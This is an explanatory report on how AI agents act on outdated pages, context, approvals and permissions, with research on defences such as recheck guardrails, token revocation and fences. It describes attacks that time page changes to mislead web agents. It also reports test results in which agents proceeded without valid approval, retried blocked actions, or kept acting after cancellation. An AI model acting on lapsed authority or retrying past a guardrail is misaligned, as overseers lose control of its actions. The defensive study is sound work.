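Each agent faced 14 cases, and the agents failed in 125 of the 140 combinations of agent and case. The three agents that coped with layout changes select a button by its identity in the page's code instead of clicking at a position on the screen. This resembles using a file descriptor instead of a file name. If the button is gone, the click fails instead of landing on an advertisement. But selecting a button by its identity doesn't help when the price changes, because the same button now buys the ticket for $700.

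The failure rate would probably be much lower in ordinary use, because Jiang and colleagues timed the changes on their own pages to happen while the agents were thinking. Two of the real-website cases were also very strict. An agent failed if it reported a share or bitcoin price that had changed since it read the page, and those prices change every few seconds.

Their defence records changes to the page's contents and to the size of its elements while the model generates its next action. Just before the agent acts, the software checks this record and, if anything relevant has changed, cancels the action and alerts the user. They added the defence to one agent and ran each of the 14 cases ten times without a failure. It took less than 0.05 seconds per step. Prompting the agent to watch for page changes, without the defence, had no measurable effect.

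A gap of about 0.13 seconds remains between this final check and the click. Jiang and colleagues calculated how likely an attacker is to hit it with a single change. If the thinking time is equally likely to be anything from *a* to *b* seconds and the remaining gap lasts *w* seconds, the best chance is:

w / (b − a) = 0.13 / (15 − 10) = 2.6%

The attack succeeded only twice in one set of 1,000 trials and three times in another. Real thinking times don't follow the formula exactly. An attacker who could tell when the agent was about to act would succeed more often, as Borisov and colleagues did against Dean and Hu's defence.

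The absence of failures doesn't mean the agent finished its tasks, since a cancelled action also counts as a success for the defence. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that harmless changes, such as a refreshed advertisement, will cause needless pauses. On a page where a share price changes every few seconds, an agent that takes ten seconds to decide might hardly ever act. The defence also monitors only the page. If the seller raises the price on its server without updating the page, the defence has no change to record. A purchasing agent is safer if it can send its price limit with the order, so that the seller's system rejects the order when the price is too high.

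### Old results in the agent's context

Watching the current page doesn't help when the agent is relying on something it read twenty steps ago. In *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) describe an agent that maintains an online shop and reads in a settings file that orders of 100 or more ship free. Somebody then lowers the threshold to 50. When a user asks whether an order of 60 ships free, the agent wrongly says no, because its context still contains the old version of the file.

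They built 40 tasks of this kind. In each one, the agent had to answer a question from a set of documents that contained a false statement. The test software corrected the file as soon as the agent had read the statement. Without this change, all three models answered all 40 questions correctly.

| What the agent received after the correction | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
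| Nothing | 20 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| A notice naming the changed file | 26 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| The exact change, which it had to view before answering | 36 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| The correct text in place of the old text | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

The last row shows the results for Concord, the system that Liu and colleagues propose. It records where each tool result came from and monitors the source. When the source changes, Concord corrects the old text in the agent's context, or removes it and prompts the agent to read the source again. It used 46 percent less text than showing the agent the exact change. But in this test Concord received notice of every correction immediately. For a source outside the company, it may have to poll for changes, so it would detect a designation no sooner than any other software that polls at the same interval.

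*EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) also found that showing an agent the current value works better than reminding it to check. In its tests, agents booked clinic appointments, and the location of a session changed after the agent had seen it. Claude Opus 5 booked correctly in none of 16 tasks when the confirmation page showed nothing extra. A reminder with a link to the original record raised this to two, and the agent followed the link only once. When the page displayed the current location, the agent booked correctly in 15.

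The same model did much better at approving insurance claims after the policy's limit changed. It got all ten right without help and looked up the policy again every time. The instructions for this task mentioned the policy in force at the time of approval, which may have prompted it to look. But Claude Sonnet 5 had the same instructions and got only one of ten right. When the approval page showed the current policy, it got nine right, and Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from none to five. These are small samples from a simulated workplace, with one run of each task under each condition, so they don't show how often agents make such mistakes in practice.

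An agent may skip a second check because it can take only a limited number of actions. *Experience Rot* (2026) cites a test by Nakayashiki in which agents inherited notes containing an outdated rule. The agents rarely checked the source record when allowed two verification actions out of six, but did so in 88.7 percent of cases when allowed four. A company that limits an agent's tool calls to save money may therefore make it less likely to check.

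Models are also poor at judging whether enough time has passed to look something up again. Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, asked people whether an assistant should repeat a lookup or rely on what it had already found. They used 1,864 conversations, each in three versions with a short, medium or long pause before the last question, and kept the 3,016 cases in which people had a clear preference. Even with a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65 percent for agreement with these preferences, where guessing would score 50. The models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better. Telling them to consider the time had little effect on most models, but further training on such cases looked promising.

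Tools, like facts, can go out of date. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) measures how often agents call a command that used to work but no longer does. Claude Sonnet 5 did this 2.33 times per task and Gemini 3.5 Flash 0.93 times. Giving the agents a memory halved Gemini's figure but raised the older Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 2.38 to 2.76. Such mistakes are less dangerous than relying on an old sanctions result, because a command that no longer exists usually returns an error.

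### Approvals that no longer match the action

A manager's approval can also go out of date while the agent still relies on it. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, describe a team that has spent nine credits of its ten-credit daily limit. An agent asks for approval to transfer one more. While the manager is deciding, another agent spends the last credit. The transfer would have been within the limit when the agent asked, but would now exceed it.

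For the distributor's own budget, the software can check again when the manager answers, or it can reserve the credit while the manager decides. The distributor can't stop a supplier from being added to the sanctions list in that time, so the software has to repeat the sanctions check after a long approval.

An approval may also never have covered the agent's action. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 published security advisories for since-fixed flaws in the agent products OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. In 12, nothing had changed between the approval and the action. In one of these, the user approved a command on a screen that left out part of it. In the other five, the approval remained in force after something it depended on had changed, such as the contents of an approved script. Acting faster after the approval would help only with those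 five. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so the proportions may not hold for other products.

LangChain, a widely used toolkit for building agents, can pause an agent until a person approves its next action. It then carries out the action without rechecking the facts behind the approval. Santos-Grueiro tested this by altering those facts while the approval was pending. Agents then tried 28 times to change a ticket, a record in a tracking system, and all 28 changes went through without valid approval. In matching tests, a check added just before the action stopped all 28.

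The agent's own actions can also invalidate an approval. In another case, five models each requested two changes to the same ticket, and the approver allowed both. Under the test's rules, the first change invalidated the approval for the second, but LangChain made the second change anyway. Similarly, a manager could approve two $6,000 orders because each approval screen shows $10,000 left in the budget.

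A guardrail can also mistake separate approvals for a single one that nobody gave. Suppose one manager approves an order at $9,200. The supplier raises the price to $9,600, and another manager approves the new price but then withdraws that approval. The guardrail might check whether any approval for the order is in force, and separately whether anybody has approved the current price. Both checks pass, although no approval in force covers $9,600. Santos-Grueiro's solution requires a single approval that meets every condition. This error appears only in cases built for the study, not in the 17 advisories.

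Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice such changes themselves. The prompt told them to act only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. In 14 runs per model, a condition changed without notice, but the agent could have discovered the change by rereading the record. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead without valid approval in eight of these runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in nine and Google's Gemma 4 31B in 13. The models did this much less often when they were notified. In a larger set of 36 runs per model, which included withdrawn permissions, GPT went ahead once after a notice, Sonnet never and Gemma ten times. But Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, often sent the final action together with the preparation for it, so no notice could reach it in time.

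### Which changes should stop an action

A guardrail that checks at the moment of the action needs a rule for which changes matter. Databases often give each record a version number that goes up with every change. The guardrail can block the action if the number has changed since the agent read the record, or it can check the conditions for the action, such as whether an approval is still in force. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on 16 database operations, such as deleting a file or granting access.

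| Check | Unsafe actions, as a share of all trials | Harmless changes that stopped the action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% |
| A separate check before the action | 45.5% | 0% |
| Version number, in one step with the action | 0% | 80% |
| Safety conditions, in one step with the action | 0% | 0% |

The separate check did no better than no check because the test made every change just after the check and before the action. When changes came at random times, unsafe actions occurred in at most 0.2 percent of attempts with the separate check and in up to 66 percent without any check. A separate lookup just before payment therefore protects well against a new designation, but less well against a thief who times a change to a supplier's bank details.

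Checking safety conditions works well only if someone has listed them all. When Zheng and colleagues added five hazards that the conditions didn't cover, such as an expired approval, the check allowed all five. The version check caught three of them because it reacts to any change in the record.

A guardrail can combine the two methods by looking more closely when a version number changes. *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (2026) illustrates this with an agent that is about to refund 80 under its spending limit. The agent goes ahead if the limit changes to 90, but the guardrail blocks the refund if the limit changes to 50 or somebody has already made the refund. If only a display name has changed, the agent just has to refresh that detail. When a change undermines the plan but the task may still be possible, the agent has to plan again.

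The guardrail itself should record the version number. When Zheng and colleagues relied on the number the model wrote in its request, 4.9 percent of decisions led to an unsafe action, because models sometimes wrote a different number from the one they had seen. If a model happened to write the new number, the check passed.

The information in a refusal also affects whether an agent tries again. Zheng and colleagues blocked actions that had become unsafe and counted how often four small models retried. When the refusal reported only a version change and included a possibly outdated copy of the record, the models retried in 48.2 percent of cases. Providing the current record lowered the rate to 26.6 percent. Also explaining that the action no longer met a condition lowered it to 5.2 percent, and naming the condition lowered it to 1.6 percent. A guardrail should therefore tell the purchasing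 agent that the supplier is under sanctions, not just that the payment failed, and still block every retry.

A check after the action can also be wrong. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes requests that time out after the service has already carried them out, and services that keep showing the old state for a while. A purchasing agent whose payment timed out might look at the account, see no payment and pay again. Giving each payment a unique number and having the bank reject duplicates can prevent this.

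### Seconds between calls and hours between downloads

Combining the sanctions check and the payment in one tool doesn't help if the check reads an old list. Zheng and colleagues tried a guardrail that checked permissions and acted in a single step, but read the permissions from an outdated copy. It allowed actions for which permission had already been withdrawn.

A rough calculation shows that the age of the list matters much more than the gap between the check and the payment. Suppose a treasury changes its list twice a week, or once every 302,400 seconds on average. With Lilienthal and Hong's gap of 1.70 seconds, a change would fall between the check and the payment about once in 178,000 payments. Combining the calls would reduce this to once in 4.3 million. But if the distributor downloads a copy of the list once a day, about one payment in eight would be checked against an outdated copy.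 In both cases, most of the affected payments would go to suppliers that the change doesn't concern.

A combined tool could solve both problems if its first step fetched the current list from the treasury. Each payment would then depend on the treasury's server responding, and the guardrail would need a rule for when it doesn't.

A gap of seconds matters more for prices and stock levels, which can change at any moment. For sanctions, the distributor gains most by downloading the list more often. With hourly downloads, the copy is out of date only 0.6 percent of the time. A forty-minute wait for a manager's approval is then the larger risk, because the list changes during 0.8 percent of such waits. Repeating the check after the approval removes nearly all of that risk.

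## Permissions withdrawn while a task is running

An agent's permission can change during a task, just as a price or a supplier's status can. Suppose the food distributor's purchasing agent starts a two-hour restocking task at 14:00 and places an order on a wholesale marketplace every two minutes. With each order it sends an access token, a piece of data that proves it may act for the distributor. The distributor's login service issued the token, which is valid for one hour. At 14:10 the purchasing manager sees that the agent is ordering too much and withdraws its permission.

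The marketplace may validate the token locally, by checking the issuer's signature and the expiry time without contacting the issuer. Both checks still pass, so the agent can keep ordering until the token expires at 15:00 and the issuer refuses to replace it. Cloud services have traditionally worked this way. Microsoft says that a Microsoft 365 user could keep access for up to an hour after an administrator had revoked it.

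The marketplace could instead check the token with the issuer before accepting each order. It would then refuse the first order after 14:10. But every order would have to wait for the issuer's response, and if the issuer were down, the marketplace would have to either accept orders without the check or refuse them all.

The issuer can also push a notice of the withdrawal to the marketplace, which then refuses the token even though it hasn't expired. Issuers that use this method may grant longer-lived tokens because a notice can end them early, but these tokens do more damage if the notice gets lost. Microsoft issues tokens that last up to 28 hours and warns that notices can take up to 15 minutes to arrive.

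| How the marketplace learns of the withdrawal | When the agent loses access | Orders placed after the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| It asks the issuer each time | 14:10 | 0 |
| A pushed notice arrives after 15 minutes | 14:25 | 7 or 8 |
| It validates a one-hour token locally | 15:00 | 25 |
| The notice gets lost and the token lasts 28 hours | After the task has finished | 55 |

When services validate tokens locally, shorter token lifetimes reduce the damage an agent can do after its permission is withdrawn. With a ten-minute token, the agent could place at most five more orders. But Microsoft found that shorter lifetimes made its services less reliable without eliminating the risk. As with short-lived web certificates, the tokens must be renewed more often, so a fault at the issuer is more likely to interrupt legitimate work.

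### Pushed notices at Microsoft

Microsoft's login service, Entra ID, pushes notices to services such as Exchange (email) and SharePoint (file storage). Microsoft calls this continuous access evaluation and bases it on the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), a standard for such notices within the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework. The foundation is a non-profit that maintains login standards. According to Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026), Microsoft released a public preview in October 2020 and the finished version in January 2022.

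When an administrator revokes a user's sessions, Entra ID notifies the services. The next time a service receives the user's token, it rejects the token and returns a "claim challenge". A program that can handle the challenge discards its stored token and requests a new one, and Entra ID rechecks the user's status. An agent that can't handle it might treat the rejection as a temporary error and keep sending the same token.

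The delay depends on what the administrator changes, according to Microsoft.

| Change | Documented delay |
|---|---|
| The user moves outside the permitted network addresses | None |
| An administrator disables the account or revokes its sessions | Usually short, but up to 15 minutes |
| An administrator changes the user's group or an access policy | Up to one day, or two hours for some policy changes |
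| An administrator enables a disabled account again | About 15 minutes in SharePoint and Teams, 35 to 40 in Exchange |

If the purchasing manager removed the agent from a group called "Purchasing", the agent could therefore finish its two-hour task before the change took effect. For urgent changes, Microsoft advises revoking the user's sessions as well. Revoking sessions doesn't take effect promptly for guest accounts, which a company might give to a contractor's agent, because the system doesn't support them.

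Agents often log in with a software identity instead of a person's account. Disabling that identity can end the agent's access to Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, within minutes if Microsoft's system supports the identity and the agent requests the right option. Otherwise, the agent keeps access until its token expires, normally after 60 to 90 minutes, according to Collab365's *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026).

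Microsoft maintains that 28-hour tokens don't weaken security, because events rather than token expiry end a user's access. Office 365 IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) accepts this only if all applications act on notices of those events. An application that ignores them would be safer with a one-hour token.

### How long deleted keys keep working

Microsoft's figures are documented limits, but Leon, of the security company Aikido, measured the delay for one kind of credential in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*. An API key is a string that lets software use a service such as Google Maps or the Gemini models, and it has no short expiry that would stop it working if its deletion took effect late. Leon created a key, deleted it and then sent three to five requests a second until Google had accepted none for several minutes.

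In ten trials, the deleted keys kept working for about 8 to 23 minutes, with a median of around 16. According to Google's deletion screen, a deleted key can no longer make requests. Leon reported the problem, but Google closed the report as "won't fix", apparently because it considers the delay a known property of the system.

Google's servers receive the deletion at different times, so the key doesn't stop working all at once. One minute after deletion, Google accepted 79 percent of the requests in one trial and only 5 percent in another. A single refused request therefore doesn't prove that a key is dead. If 5 percent of requests still succeed and each one reaches a server at random, a program that tries 20 times has a good chance of getting through:

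1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

An agent that automatically retries failed calls could do this without any bad intent.

Other credentials stop working much sooner. Google's service account keys, which identify programs, took about 5 seconds, and its newer Gemini keys took about a minute. Leon argues that Google could therefore make the older keys stop working sooner too. But even a short delay can matter. Leon cites a finding by Eduard Agavriloae that deleted Amazon Web Services keys worked for another four seconds, long enough for an attacker to use them to create new credentials, which deleting the old key doesn't remove.

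Leon recommends allowing 30 minutes for a key's deletion to take effect and watching the key's use during that time. The distributor controls the guardrail, so it can stop its own agent sooner by blocking it there. That won't stop a thief who uses a copy of the key on another computer.

### Zanzibar and the "new enemy" problem

*Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that stores permissions for Google's documents, photos and calendars. The system holds more than two trillion entries and copies them to more than 30 locations, so that most checks can use a nearby copy. Some copies are always slightly behind, but Google has a way to make sure that a check takes a particular change into account.

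This creates the "new enemy" problem, the paper's term for a server applying an old permission to new content. Suppose the distributor has an online document that a freight broker's agent may read. At 10:00:00 the manager removes the broker's access. Five seconds later, a colleague adds the highest freight rates the distributor will pay. The broker's agent then opens the document through a data centre that has received the new text but not the permission change. It reads the rates and can quote just below them.

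The old permission does harm here because the server applies it to newer text. If neither the withdrawal nor the new text had reached the data centre, the broker's agent would have seen only what it was allowed to read a few seconds earlier.

Zanzibar prevents this with a consistency token, which Google calls a "zookie". It contains a time rather than a permission. When the colleague saves the rates, the document application asks Zanzibar whether the colleague may edit the document. Zanzibar checks its latest data and returns a token with the time of that check. The application stores the token together with the new text in one atomic step. Whenever someone tries to read that text, the application sends the token to Zanzibar, which must use permissions at least as recent as the time in the token:

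T(removal) < T(new text) ≤ T(permissions used for the check)

The removal came before the new text, so any copy of the permissions recent enough for the check must include the removal. If the nearest copy is too old, Zanzibar gets newer data from another region. The order of the timestamps is reliable because Google's Spanner database guarantees that if one change could have led to another, the earlier change gets the earlier timestamp.

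Always using the latest permissions would be simpler, but every check might then have to wait for a distant data centre. A nearby copy of the permissions is usually recent enough when a token is more than ten seconds old. Pang and colleagues found that checks with these older tokens were about a hundred times as common as checks with newer ones, and that half of the older-token checks took about 3 milliseconds or less.

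The token guarantees only that the permissions are as recent as the text. If the manager removes the broker's access and nobody edits the document, the stored token doesn't change, so the broker's agent may be able to read the old text a little longer. When someone wants to change a document, Zanzibar always uses the latest permissions. A payment is more like a change than a read, so a guardrail should also use the latest permissions for payments.

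### Permission that can end during use

Zanzibar makes one decision for each request, but a single request can start something that lasts for hours. The purchasing agent might open a live feed of wholesale prices at 14:00 and leave it open all afternoon. If the service checks permission only when the feed opens, withdrawing that permission at 14:10 does not stop the feed.

Park and Sandhu, in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, published in 2004, proposed a general model of access that includes this case. Earlier models mostly decided at the time of the request. Park and Sandhu added decisions that the system repeats during use, and expressed the difference with two rules:

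allowed(s, o, r) ⇒ preA(ATT(s), ATT(o), r)

stopped(s, o, r) ⇐ ¬onA(ATT(s), ATT(o), r)

Here s is the agent, o is the price feed and r is the right to read it. ATT stands for attributes, such as the agent's department or the feed's price. Under the "allowed" rule, the agent can start reading only if it first passes a test (preA). Under the "stopped" rule, the system must stop the reading if the agent fails another test (onA) at any point while it is reading.

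The model also covers conditions, such as business hours, and obligations, which are actions the user must take to keep access. Using a resource can also change the attributes. For example, a prepaid balance can fall as the agent reads the feed, and the system can cut the agent off when the balance reaches zero. In another of Park and Sandhu's examples, only ten people may use something at once, so when an eleventh arrives, the system stops whoever started first.

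Park and Sandhu deliberately left out how a system gets up-to-date attributes and how often it repeats the test. In theory the test must hold at every moment, but they expected real systems to run it periodically or after certain events. If the price service tests every ten minutes, the agent can keep reading the feed for up to ten minutes after the manager's decision. Similarly, under Microsoft's system, people editing a document together may keep access until they close it, even after a policy change that should have removed them.

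### Halt, undo or hand over

Withdrawing a permission during a task can leave work half done. By 14:10 the purchasing agent has placed five of its 60 orders. It may also have reserved a truck, scheduled a payment for 15:00, and cancelled a contract with one supplier but not yet ordered from the replacement.

The agent must stop at once and start nothing new, but the distributor can't rely on the agent's software to ensure this. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six widely used agent toolkits and found that actions could still take effect after a user had cancelled a task or its time limit had passed. The common protocols don't guarantee that work will stop either. Under A2A, which connects agents to each other, a cancellation is only an attempt. Under MCP, which connects agents to tools, the receiver "is not obligated to actually stop the work", according to documentation quoted in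 *Airlock* (2026).

Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that a task can continue even after the controller has received confirmation of the cancellation, revoked the token and seen the agent's program exit. If a queue has already accepted a job, another program can still carry it out. They propose adding a "fence" to each service that carries out actions, to refuse any job that depends on the old permission. In their tests, a job scheduled earlier still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that only withdrew the permission. It failed in both runs that added a fence.

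Undoing work is harder, because cancelling the truck also requires permission, and the agent no longer has any. A manager or a separate program has to cancel it. If the manager stopped the agent only because of a budget mistake, the distributor could let the agent keep the right to cancel its own orders. Keeping that right would be dangerous if a thief might be controlling the agent, since cancelling every order could empty the warehouse.

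Anything that can't be safely undone has to be referred to a person, with a record of what the agent did. The record should draw on information from the bank and the suppliers as well as the agent, because the agent's account may be wrong.

| State of the work at 14:10 | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Not started | The other 55 orders | The agent drops them |
| Waiting to run | The payment due at 15:00 | Staff cancel it and get the bank's confirmation |
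| Done and easy to reverse | The truck reservation | Staff or a separate program cancel it |
| Done and hard to reverse | A payment that has reached the supplier | A manager decides whether to ask for a refund |
| Half done | The old contract has ended but the new order hasn't gone out | A manager quickly decides whether to finish the job |
| Unknown | An order that timed out | Staff check the supplier's records before anyone tries again |

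A payment to a supplier under sanctions is an exception, because sending the money back can itself break the law.

The case in the last row needs its own status in the software. Zhu and Wang's system reports that a permission is no longer in use, that it is still in use, or that the evidence is insufficient. It never treats a timeout as proof that the work has stopped. A report that the permission is no longer in use doesn't mean that anyone has reversed the actions already taken under it.

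### When the agent has passed its permission on

Suppose the purchasing agent asks a freight agent to book transport, and the freight agent asks a third agent to complete the customs forms. Each of these two agents needs a credential derived from its delegator's, preferably with narrower rights. When the manager stops the purchasing agent, the other two should stop as well.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation (South, 2025), calls this problem "largely unsolved". It is easier to handle if each agent has to get its credential from a central server, a method known as token exchange. The server can then track the derived credentials and refuse to issue more, although each request adds a delay. With some newer tokens, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, an agent can create a copy with fewer permissions without contacting the issuer. The issuer may not know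 that the copy exists, so it has no clear way to announce that the copy is no longer valid.

Exchanging tokens can also extend access past the original expiry time. If the freight agent exchanges its parent's token at 14:09 for a new one-hour token, the new token lasts until 15:09, nine minutes longer than the original. The customs agent could extend the chain again at 15:08. An issuer can prevent this by never letting a new token outlast the one it was exchanged for.

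South suggests pushed notices as one way to reach the whole chain. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens when such a notice reaches only part of the chain. They used real CAEP notices on 16 cloud machines. A login server sent each notice to two receivers, and each receiver passed it to four gateways, which check an agent's permission before it uses a tool. The researchers then blocked the connection between one receiver and its gateways.

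That receiver still acknowledged the notice and stored it, so delivery looked successful from the login server. But the receiver's four gateways never got the notice, and they allowed 112 of 225 actions that should have failed. The result was the same in all 30 rounds, and again in 30 rounds on a second set of machines. Liu and colleagues had assigned exactly 112 actions to those gateways, so the proportion doesn't show how often notices get lost in practice.

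They repeated the test with a live agent that used GPT-4.1 mini, an older small model, and withdrew its permission after its first tool call. When the notices reached the gateways, the gateways refused all 31 later calls. When the notices didn't arrive, the agent made 344 further calls, which produced 145 changes to files and databases. The refusals blocked individual calls and also seem to have made the agent give up early.

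A manager's screen should therefore show a permission as withdrawn only after every gateway has confirmed the withdrawal. Liu and colleagues also require evidence from the files and databases that no forbidden change occurred during a set period. Even then, the result covers only registered gateways.

South also recommends limiting how many actions a credential allows, so that an agent can do only limited damage if notice of a withdrawal arrives late. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, compared this limit with other methods in a simulation where an agent performed 100 operations per unit of time.

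| Method | Operations after the withdrawal |
|---|---|
| Token that expires after 60 units of time | 6,000 |
| Periodic check with the issuer | 2,400 |
| Pushed notice that takes 5 units | 500 |
| Limit of 50 operations per credential | 50 |

The figures for expiry and pushed notices are the agent's speed multiplied by the delay, so they would double for an agent twice as fast, while the limit of 50 would stay the same. But a credential limited to five orders could still allow five very large ones, so the distributor should limit the amount of money too. The limit also applies separately to each credential, so if the purchasing agent and its two sub-agents could each place five orders, they could place 15 in total after the withdrawal.

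*Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) proposes sub-agent credentials that stop working unless the parent agent regularly proves that it is active. This would stop sub-agents that never receive a revocation notice, but a crash or network fault at the parent would stop them too.

Stopping every sub-agent can also be a mistake. The freight agent may work for both the purchasing agent and the warehouse. If the manager withdraws only the purchasing agent's permission, the freight agent should drop that agent's bookings and continue with the warehouse's. *VERA* (2026) points out that lists of revoked certificates can't express this, because they cancel a whole credential instead of one link between two agents. The freight agent's credential is still good, so the gateway needs to identify which permission each booking relies on. Zhu and Wang would let a booking continue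 only if the warehouse's permission is enough to justify it, and would require the system to record the switch. Otherwise, the freight agent could finish the purchasing agent's bookings under the warehouse's name.

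## Deciding when an agent should proceed, wait or refuse

In each case so far, software had to act on information that might be wrong or out of date. The right response depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do and how long the software can wait for a better answer.

| Case | Harm if wrongly allowed | Harm if wrongly blocked | Reversibility | Who gains from a failed check | Time available |
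|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to a supplier under sanctions | The supplier gets forbidden money and the payer is liable | An honest supplier gets its money late | Poor, and sending the money back can break the law | The newly listed supplier | Usually days |
| Bank card of a customer under sanctions | The customer empties the account | An innocent person can't buy food or travel | None once the cash is out | The customer | Seconds |
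| Recalled infant formula | A baby may fall seriously ill | The parent buys another brand | Good until the baby drinks it | Usually nobody | Hours or days |
| Revoked web certificate | A thief can read passwords | Visitors can't reach the site | Poor | A thief who can block the check | Under a second |
| Bot score or usage quota | Some unwanted traffic or excess use | A website or cloud service stops for everyone | Good | Bot operators and heavy users | Milliseconds |
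| File that a root program opens | A user reads a secret file | The user has to ask again | None | The user who supplied the file name | Microseconds |
| Withdrawn permission of an agent | The agent places unwanted orders | Work stops halfway | Mixed | A thief who has the agent's token | Seconds or minutes |

A supplier's invoice is usually due in days, so the guardrail can hold the payment with little harm. A browser can't hold a page that long because users expect it to load right away. The bank card is the hardest case because wrongly approving a withdrawal and wrongly refusing one both do serious harm, and the customer is waiting at the cash machine.

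As with web certificates, someone who benefits from a failed check may cause the failure or act quickly while it lasts. The average failure rate is then a poor measure of the risk.

### A cost rule for old copies

A company might try to set its freshness limit by comparing costs. Suppose a supplier comes under sanctions at an average rate λ, a wrongful payment costs L, and waiting for a new list costs C. (This λ is the rate for one supplier, so it is far lower than the rate at which the whole list changes.) If the copy has age a, the probability that the supplier has joined the list since then is 1 − e^(−λa). Paying at once is cheaper on average while:

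(1 − e^(−λa))L < C

When λa is small, 1 − e^(−λa) is almost equal to λa, so the oldest acceptable copy has an age of about:

a ≈ C / (λL)

Suppose, for illustration, that one supplier in 10,000 comes under sanctions each year (a rate of 0.0001) and that a delay costs £20. Let L be £300,000, OFSI's starting figure when it calculated Deutsche Bank's penalty.

20 / (0.0001 × 300,000) = 0.67 years

The agent could therefore use an eight-month-old copy. If L were £1,000,000, the legal maximum in the Deutsche Bank case, the agent could still use a copy that is 73 days old.

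No company should screen its payments against an eight-month-old list. The formula's limit is too long partly because it treats a newly listed supplier as no more likely than any other to request a payment. At MidFirst, though, 98 percent of the money moved within six hours of the designation. If a newly listed supplier is 20 times as likely as the others to request a payment, the limit falls to 12 days.

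The formula also covers only one payment at a time, but an old copy of the list affects every payment the agent makes. If the agent pays 50 different suppliers in a day and fetching a new list costs £20, a single fetch protects all 50 payments, so the limit falls to about five days. With both corrections, it is about six hours.

An agent can't use the average rate of new designations to correct for an old copy of the sanctions list if somebody can deliberately stop the copy from updating. A supplier who can overload the screening service chooses both when the updates stop and when to send the invoice, so the average rate is no longer a good measure of the risk.

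The most basic objection is that the law forbids the payment rather than permitting it in exchange for a fine. A company that had calculated that the risk of using an eight-month-old list was acceptable would be unlikely to get the credit that Deutsche Bank got for having no reason to suspect a breach. L also excludes the harm to others when a sanctioned party gets the money.

The limit depends heavily on C, the cost of fetching a new list. If that cost is a penny instead of £20, the limit for a single payment falls from eight months to three hours. The agent therefore has little reason to use an old copy while the source is working, but the decision is harder when it can't get a new one.

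The cost rule is reasonable for checks where a mistake, such as using an old catalogue price, costs only money. For sanctions checks, the distributor should set a fixed limit based on how often it can get a new list and how quickly payments go out.

### The harm from refusing

A guardrail could avoid forbidden payments by refusing whenever it has any doubt, but this would hurt many innocent people. According to Visa, when a bank's systems fail and card payments don't go through, the consequences include lost revenue, a surge in customer calls, damage to the bank's reputation and attention from regulators. Visa was promoting a service that prevents such refusals, so it had an interest in making the harm look large.

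European Union lawmakers dropped the sanctions check on each instant euro transfer because it led providers to reject so many legitimate payments. A purchasing agent that refused at every alert would be close to useless at Starling's rate of one alert for every five past payments. A distributor with a few hundred known suppliers should get far fewer alerts.

Refusal can also do harm that is hard to measure in money. A clinic may run out of dialysis fluid because an agent refuses to pay a supplier that shares a name with somebody on a list. Under the cost rule, this delay would have a very large C, so the payment would go through. But the payment is still illegal if the supplier is the listed party, so a quick answer from a person would help the clinic more than a different formula would.

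### Consistency and availability

The CAP theorem describes a similar choice for data shared by several connected machines. If the connection between them breaks, the system can ensure that every answer reflects the latest data or keep every machine answering, but it can't guarantee both. The letters stand for consistency, availability and partition, the term for such a break.

When the distributor's guardrail can't reach the source of its list, it can either hold payments and lose availability, or keep paying and risk acting on data that no longer agrees with the treasury's. While the connection works, it can keep paying from a list that matches the treasury's, with only a short delay to fetch it.

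The guardrail can't distinguish a broken connection from a very slow one, so its time limit determines when it must either let the agent proceed or refuse. Retrying only postpones that choice, and retrying forever has the same effect as refusing.

The distributor doesn't need one answer for everything the agent does. It can go through the agent's actions and consider which of them could break the law if the list had changed. These limits are examples:

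| Action | Oldest acceptable sanctions list | If no copy is recent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Compare prices | No limit | Proceed |
| Cancel an order | No limit | Proceed |
| Place an order | 24 hours | Hold |
| Pay an invoice on its due date | 1 hour | Hold |
| Pay early because the supplier asked | A new copy every time | Hold for a person |

A system that acts while disconnected has to find and correct its mistakes once the connection returns. For example, a cash machine that can't reach the bank can't check the customer's balance, but it may still pay out up to a fixed sum, such as $200. The bank later updates the balance and can charge a customer who has overdrawn the account. It accepts some mistakes because it has limited their size and can usually recover the money.

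### Choices between paying and refusing

Card networks use the same idea, which they call stand-in processing. When the bank that issued a card can't answer because of an outage or a network problem, Visa approves or declines the purchase under rules the bank set in advance. Paymentology's *Stand-in Processing* describes one payments company's version, in which clients choose the card products, spending limits and risk thresholds. During an outage, the company's system answers the card network and stores a message about each decision to send when the client's system is back.

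Visa's newer version of the service uses a machine-learning model to make decisions based on the cardholder's past purchases. This wouldn't work for sanctions, because a supplier's payment history doesn't show whether a treasury added it to a sanctions list this morning.

The distributor's small spending allowance for outages works the same way, if the service that counts spending adds up the purchases afterwards. But a cap doesn't solve the problem for sanctions, because even a small payment to a listed party is forbidden. OFSI criticised Wise over a withdrawal of only £250.

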